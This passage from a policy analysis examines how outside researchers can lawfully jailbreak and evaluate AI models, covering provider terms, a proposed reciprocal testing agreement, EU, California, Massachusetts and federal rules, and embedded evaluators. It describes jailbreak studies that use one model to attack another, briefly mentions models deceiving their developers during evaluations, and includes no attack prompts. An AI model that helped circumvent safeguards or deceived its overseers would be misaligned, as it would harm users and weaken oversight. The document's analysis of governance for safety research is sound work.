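If universities and nonprofits decide who counts as a researcher, they may favour their own people. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme could have "severe limitations" if companies accepted only a few partners or left out critical ones. They suggest that the US research resource help choose the partners and include international universities and nonprofits.

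Letting organisations vouch for researchers would widen access without opening it to everyone. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, co-wrote the proposal but might not have met its requirement for institutional affiliation unless an organisation had vouched for him. Universities could also be cautious because they would answer for misuse of their keys, which would give a legal office that already dislikes jailbreak research another reason to refuse it.

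Public criteria and a right of appeal would help, and at least one partner should accept people with no institutional affiliation. Even an imperfect set of 30 gatekeepers would be better than asking the company whose model is being tested, because a researcher refused by one could try another.

### Promises that companies can withdraw

A company that makes a voluntary promise can usually end it. Twitter, for instance, opened an API for researchers in 2021 and later shut it down. Anthropic reserves the right to change its bounty policy at any time, although the old version still covers flaws reported before a change. That exception protects people who have already reported their results, but not a team that is still testing.

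OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement overrides earlier communications, so a customer might not be able to rely on a safe harbour that OpenAI posted on a web page before the contract began. A waiver in the usage policy or an order form would be safer. The waiver should also state that registered studies may finish under the rules in force when they began.

A promise with those terms would be worth having even if the company might end it in a year, because most studies take less time than that. The company would also face criticism for withdrawing a public commitment, which it doesn't face when it quietly refuses an emailed request.

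### What a promise from provider B would change

If the provider of target model B adopts the 2024 proposal in full, the university team can carry out the second of its five acts, attacking B, without breaching B's terms or losing its account, as long as it follows the rules.

The promise does not bind the companies behind attacker model A and judge model C. Similarly, OpenAI's safety bounty requires people who test connections between its agents and outside tools to comply with the terms of any third parties involved.

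The problem would remain even if all three providers adopted the proposal. Each would promise to tolerate research into its own systems, but in this experiment the team is using A to write attacks and C to grade answers, not studying either one. HackerOne's standard has the same gap because it applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

A full comparison across five providers and three roles needs 15 permissions. If every provider adopted a safe harbour for attacks on its own model, the team would have five of the 15.

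If the confidentiality rule requires the team to keep B's weakness secret for 90 days, sending the successful attacks to C for grading may break it, because C's provider receives them. Anthropic's bounty rules forbid researchers from telling third parties about a flaw in its systems without Anthropic's confirmation, but let them report similar flaws to other companies. The team could tell OpenAI that an attack works on GPT-6.2 Astra, but probably not that it also works on Claude.

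Training and publishing the classifier would also remain uncertain. B's provider would waive its restrictions for the "limited purpose" of research on its model. Training a classifier to grade that research probably fits that purpose, but releasing it for anyone to use might not. A and C would also still have their own limits on reuse.

### What a reciprocal promise would have to say

To close these gaps, providers would have to permit all three roles and accept one another's registered studies. An agreement could contain the following terms.

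1. **Target.** Each provider lets registered teams attack its models and waives its anti-circumvention clause and any ban on uninvited safety testing. A short list of excluded subjects applies to all members.
2. **Attacker.** Each provider lets teams use its models to write attacks on other members' models, and on models that a team runs itself. If the attacker model refuses, the team may not force it to comply unless it is also a target in the study.
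3. **Judge.** Each provider lets teams submit transcripts for grading. It keeps them confidential and does not train on them, and the other members agree that sending them is not a disclosure.
4. **Reuse of outputs.** Teams may store outputs, share them with co-authors and reviewers, and train models whose only job is to classify or grade. They may publish those classifiers. Nobody may use the material to train a general-purpose model, and published transcripts carry a licence with the same limit.
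5. **Accounts.** No provider suspends a registered account without human review, except to stop an immediate danger. It does not report the study to other members as suspected misuse.
6. **Publication.** Teams report flaws to every affected member on the same day and may publish 90 days later. No member can extend the period alone.
7. **Disputes and withdrawal.** An independent panel decides whether a study was in good faith. A provider that leaves gives six months' notice and lets registered studies finish.

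The fourth term would change the most. It would give teams the authorization Anthropic requires to train classifiers on Claude's outputs, and it would let them publish classifiers trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Both companies would keep their protection against distillation, since no provider would join an agreement that let people train rival chatbots.

The members would also have to decide whether rivals' safety teams could register, given the 2025 dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI. They could admit those teams only if they publish their results and keep the test data away from the staff who train their companies' models. The members would need advice on competition law, because they would be competitors agreeing on common terms.

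Neither the 2024 proposal nor HackerOne's standard includes a reciprocal promise of this kind, but parts of it have precedents. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some safeguards for each other's tests in 2025. Under its bounty rules, GitHub, which hosts software projects, shares the substance of a report with an affected third party only after that party commits not to take legal action against the researcher. An AI provider could do the same when a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model.

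Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026). The scale would standardise how companies grade jailbreaks without permitting anyone to look for them, but it gives the companies a practical reason to grant that permission. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak is more serious if it gives attackers something they cannot already get from other tools, which now include other companies' models. Grading a jailbreak of Claude properly therefore requires knowing how competing models respond to the same request.

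Companies with strong safeguards could gain from joining, because outsiders would confirm their results. A company that expected to do badly would have good reason to stay out, and a voluntary scheme would allow it to do so.

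## Could law guarantee outside testing?

A law, unlike a voluntary agreement, would bind providers that preferred to stay out. But most current laws and bills on outside testing concern evaluators that the company hires or approves, so they would change little for a university team using ordinary API accounts.

### What a law could do

Lawmakers could require companies to admit outside evaluators, much as they require many companies to have their accounts audited. They could protect anyone who tests in good faith from lawsuits and account closures. They could also void particular contract terms.

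Laws already void some contract terms. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act voids clauses that stop individuals from publishing reviews. The EU's 2009 software directive allows anyone entitled to use a copy of a program to observe, study and test how it works, and a contract can't take that right away. The directive assumes that the user has a copy, so it hardly fits a model that runs on the provider's own computers. It might help someone testing a downloaded model, if a court accepted that model weights are a program.

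If a law voided the anti-circumvention clause, the provider could still close the team's account, so protecting testers would also require limits on account closures. A law that only required companies to admit evaluators might leave everyone else's contract unchanged.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially. Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories make detailed commitments about outside evaluators.

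Before releasing a model, a signatory normally has qualified independent evaluators test it for systemic risks, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory may skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it looked early for evaluators and found none who were qualified.

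After release, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also let them read the model's intermediate reasoning, which OpenAI's usage policies forbid ordinary customers from extracting. The provider must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train on their tests without permission.

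Under the code, the company promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for their tests or publications. Technical retaliation would presumably include closing an account. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are much better for evaluators than those of Anthropic's public bug bounty, which sets no deadline for permission to publish.

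An academic with an ordinary account probably can't rely on the promise. It comes straight after the commitment to select evaluators and give them access, so it most naturally reads as protecting the people selected. An uninvited tester could argue that "independent external evaluators" covers anyone independent and external, but would take a considerable risk. The university team would do better to apply under each company's criteria, but a study of bad medical advice might still fall outside the code's systemic risks.

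Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed in 2025. xAI, now SpaceXSI, signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these commitments. Meta refused to sign, and the Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but they can propose other ways of doing so.

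Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. This testing would be the most independent of any measure here, because the company doesn't choose the experts. However, the Commission's power to order evaluations gives testers whose accounts have been closed no direct way to get them back.

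### California requires disclosure

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and they must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved when they release a model. The law doesn't require them to give evaluators any particular access, and a company that used very few evaluators could apparently comply by disclosing that.

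Before passing SB 53, California legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out the "trust but verify" approach behind the law. According to The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, the report called for third-party evaluations with a safe harbour for the researchers who carry them out. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, but legislators left out the safe harbour that the state's own experts had recommended, so it does not protect an outsider who jailbreaks a model.

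Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without required third-party verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. If a company publishes a framework and then reports that it complied, an official with no access to the model has little to check the report against.

A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defended SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify what they claim. But the report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", so on its account the system for verifying companies' claims is still unfinished.

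The Carnegie report also illustrates how small this field is. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. Both worked on the report before they moved, so their new jobs are no reason to dismiss it. But any law that requires evaluators without industry ties will draw on the same few people.

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois goes further than California on outside checks. Its bill requires annual reports on independent third-party safety testing, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*.

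### Massachusetts would require evaluations

Section 164 of the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3228* would require large developers to hire outsiders for two jobs. An auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed its framework and the disclosure rules. A company could pass this audit by faithfully following a weak framework. An evaluator would assess the models at least once every 120 days and after each of the company's regular risk reports, and would have to say how dangerous the models are and whether the company's own assessment is right.

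The evaluator would get unredacted documents, reasonable answers to questions and access to the company's most capable frontier models. The company could impose security rules, such as requiring the evaluator to work on its premises and banning note-taking. The evaluator would have to publish the report within 30 days of delivering it, with redactions only for reasons such as protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The company couldn't completely silence a critical evaluator, though it might argue at length over what counts as a trade secret.

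The company would choose the evaluator, and would pay it unless the state found other funding. The pay could not depend on the findings, and the evaluator would have to certify its independence to the attorney general and disclose its funding. The attorney general would also set standards for evaluators, explore licensing them, and arrange public or pooled funding if the legislature paid for it.

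The penalties may have a gap. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the list of violations covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. The list does not expressly include failing to hire an evaluator. The attorney general could argue that a company without an evaluator had failed to publish the required link to the evaluator's report, but the company would reply that there was no report to link to. Conferees could fix this by adding a few words to the list.

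#### What it offers someone with an ordinary account

The section contains no safe harbour for outside testers. But it forbids developers to discriminate against "any person that has made a disclosure" under the new law, and it lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the attorney general. A tester whose account was closed after such a report could argue that the closure was discrimination.

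That argument would seldom help a jailbreak study. A critical safety incident means something like stolen model weights, a catastrophe that has happened, or a loss of control that injures someone. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but not if the deception occurred in an evaluation designed to elicit it, which is where a tester would usually find it. The provider could also say it closed the account because of the jailbreaking, not the report. The bill shifts the burden of proof onto the company only when the person complaining is an employee who deals with critical safety incidents.

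#### Whether it will pass

The Senate passed these rules on 24 July as part of a $575 million economic development package, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House had passed its own version 148 to 2 without any rules on frontier AI. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that a conference committee has had the package since 30 July and that talks were still stalled on 3 December. The bill dies unless both chambers agree on a final version by 5 January 2027.

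Senator Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, is one of the six negotiators. That helps, but he may have to make concessions because the package also covers many matters unrelated to AI. If the provisions survive, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the Massachusetts Senate amendment that added the evaluations, requires them from 1 January 2027, or from 180 days after a company first becomes large enough to qualify.

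PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supports the bill's AI language and OpenAI objects to it. OpenAI told lawmakers to consider an annual third-party audit like the one in Illinois, and warned against "fragmented oversight" around the country. OpenAI has a point about duplication, since a company might face different auditors and reporting dates in every state. An annual audit would also be much less demanding than an evaluation every four months.

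### The federal proposals

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House in July. Its requirements depend on a company's revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would also face assessments by an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Commerce Department.

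These organisations would check compliance and also assess whether a company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored. This rule gives evaluators a strong reason not to approve a model just to please a client, although it might also make them slow to approve anything unusual. The Massachusetts bill has no penalty as severe.

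Fortune published an argument in August that the bill would create a market for verification and eventually a profession, as happened with financial auditing. That would address the shortage of evaluators but would not necessarily help academics, because the bill's audit and licensing provisions deal with organisations that work for, or assess, particular developers. According to Capitol Releases, the bill would also set a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk. If that standard displaced enough state law, an experiment like the Massachusetts one could end before it produced any results.

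OpenAI has proposed that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the center could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. If the center had too few staff to meet its deadlines, compulsory testing would therefore be a formality.

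Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would instead have evaluators registered with the Commerce Department assess developers periodically, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the pay did not depend on the result. If an evaluator found an imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, it would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a judge to halt the model.

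The 72 hours would start at the end of the assessment. An evaluator who noticed the danger in the second week of an eight-week assessment could apparently wait until the eighth week to report it. A sensible evaluator would report it sooner, but a law for emergencies shouldn't depend on that.

The draft would also override some state requirements on third-party evaluations. This is awkward because Anthropic supports the Massachusetts provision, which a federal law with that wording might displace. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic considered the wording on state laws imprecise and would rewrite it.

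In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulation would serve the large companies. Compulsory evaluations do cost small developers proportionally more. The size thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and the Massachusetts bill reduce that problem, because a start-up would have to grow much larger before either applied in full.

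Federal whistleblower protections have mostly covered insiders. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect employees and contractors of AI companies who report dangers or violations. It might help a contracted evaluator, but it would not cover a doctoral student with an API account, who is neither an employee nor a contractor.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it would do | Does it reach ordinary accounts? |
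|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In force for signatories | Companies admit evaluators and promise not to retaliate against them | Probably not |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Companies disclose how they use evaluators | No |
| Massachusetts, section 164 | In conference committee | Companies hire evaluators at least every 120 days | Only through a narrow ban on punishing people who make disclosures |
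| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July | Annual audits; licensed organisations assess the largest companies | Not through the audit and licensing provisions |
| OpenAI's federal proposal | Proposal | A government body tests models before release | Not through that requirement |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Draft, under revision | Registered evaluators assess companies periodically | Not through the reported provisions |
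| Amodei's plan | Proposal | Outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories become compulsory | Not through its main measures |

None of these measures, as far as the provisions described here go, voids a ban on jailbreaking or on training a classifier.

### A law against distillation could make things worse

Anthropic called on policymakers in February to act against distillation. A law against distillation could endanger comparative testing, depending mainly on how it defined the offence.

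If Congress made it illegal to collect a model's outputs on a large scale in breach of the provider's terms, the law would cover most jailbreak studies. A university team that had Claude grade 130,000 replies could then face a federal claim, whereas it now faces a contract claim worth little more than its API bill. Providers would also decide what the law prohibited, because they write the terms.

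A narrower law would apply only to someone who used a model's outputs to train a general-purpose model that reproduced the original's abilities. It wouldn't cover most testers, who train nothing, or those who train only a classifier, which can't write an essay or a program. Lawmakers could also exempt evaluation, research and the publication of results. If someone else trained a rival model on published transcripts, that person should be liable, not the testers who published them.

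Even without a new offence, requiring providers to detect distillation could hurt testers. A company that could be fined for missing a copier, but not for wrongly banning a researcher, would tighten its filters. A right of appeal with a short deadline would at least partly correct that imbalance.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have begun to admit evaluators before any US law requires it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a specialist in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

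Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators can see that material and tell the public what they conclude. Its criteria for choosing evaluators include expertise and independence, and an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates.

A week later, law professor Evelyn Aswad responded in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), asking whether this approach would create meaningful oversight. One way to judge is to compare it with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 researchers and practitioners had signed in September. The letter calls for several evaluation organisations at each company, with full editorial control over what they write. It also says they should disclose the terms of their access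 and have no other significant commercial business with the company.

Anthropic does reasonably well on some of this. It has several evaluators, and METR will publish its findings. Accenture, however, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. Accenture may do careful work, but that relationship is hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition about other commercial business. Anthropic also decides who can evaluate its models, and giving evaluators more access would not change that.

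Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack resources, or if their findings carry little weight when the company decides what to build or release. A law could deal with the first problem by specifying access and funding. The second is harder to solve by law. Massachusetts would require the company to publish a link to a critical report, but not to change its plans.

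### Accredited evaluators or open testing?

The case for a small number of accredited evaluators is that outsiders can't detect some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because that problem arose earlier in development. Some dangers come from models that a company uses internally and may not release for months. Others depend on whether the company's monitoring works, which can't be tested by sending prompts to a public model. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument holds for any organization in that role.

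Security is another reason to favour vetted evaluators. Someone testing whether an unprotected model can design a pathogen should work in a controlled place under a duty of confidence, and a government can check that person in advance. Vetted evaluators are also easier to hold accountable than anonymous account holders, because the lead evaluator in Massachusetts would sign the report and an organisation under the FRONTIER Act could lose its licence.

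However, somebody has to choose and pay the accredited evaluators. Policymakers increasingly rely on people who audit AI systems "on behalf of the companies that create them", according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could switch to a more generous one. A ban on paying for a particular result would not have stopped this, because banks could still choose agencies that had given them generous ratings before. Pooled funding would help, but only if a public body also assigned the evaluators.

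Accredited evaluators would also answer only a limited set of questions. In the Massachusetts bill and the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk must involve roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. A chatbot that gave slightly worse medical advice in Swahili could harm far more than 50 people, one at a time, without meeting that definition. For lesser harms, the Massachusetts bill would only explore licensing evaluators.

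Open testing is better suited to problems of that kind. A Swahili-speaking doctor may think of a test that would not occur to METR, and can publish it without worrying about the next contract. The thousands of people in Gray Swan's competitions can also try more approaches than any evaluation team could. Open testers will produce some poor studies and false alarms, but other people can usually repeat their tests on released models. Readers of an embedded evaluator's report, however, have to trust someone who saw documents they can't see.

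The security objection to open testing is weaker than it seems, because criminals can buy the same ordinary accounts that testers use and will ignore the usage policy. The objection is much stronger when a tester wants to publish a working attack or has obtained dangerous instructions. A law could set rules for those cases without forbidding the test itself.

Access to unreleased or unprotected models should therefore go to accredited evaluators, and testing of released models should be open. Lawmakers can require both, but they might require only accredited access and consider the matter settled. A company could then answer an academic's request by pointing out that licensed experts have already examined the model.

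The EU's Digital Services Act offers a middle course. It requires very large online platforms to give data to researchers studying systemic risks, once a national regulator has vetted them. The platform can object to a request on certain grounds, but it doesn't select the researchers. A similar rule for AI would let a university apply once to a public body instead of asking five competing companies for permission. The rule could cover all 15 permissions in the five-provider comparison, and no company could opt out.

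Such a rule would be harder to pass than a duty to hire an auditor. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills with rules abroad, finds that the modest approaches became law because they mirrored what companies already did, while the most demanding bills stalled. Companies already hire evaluators, but they don't yet let strangers jailbreak their models, and they have respectable reasons to resist, since they want to protect their customers' data and their own reputations. A legislature could start small by protecting only the testing of released models by people at registered institutions, with a regulator keeping the list of excluded subjects.
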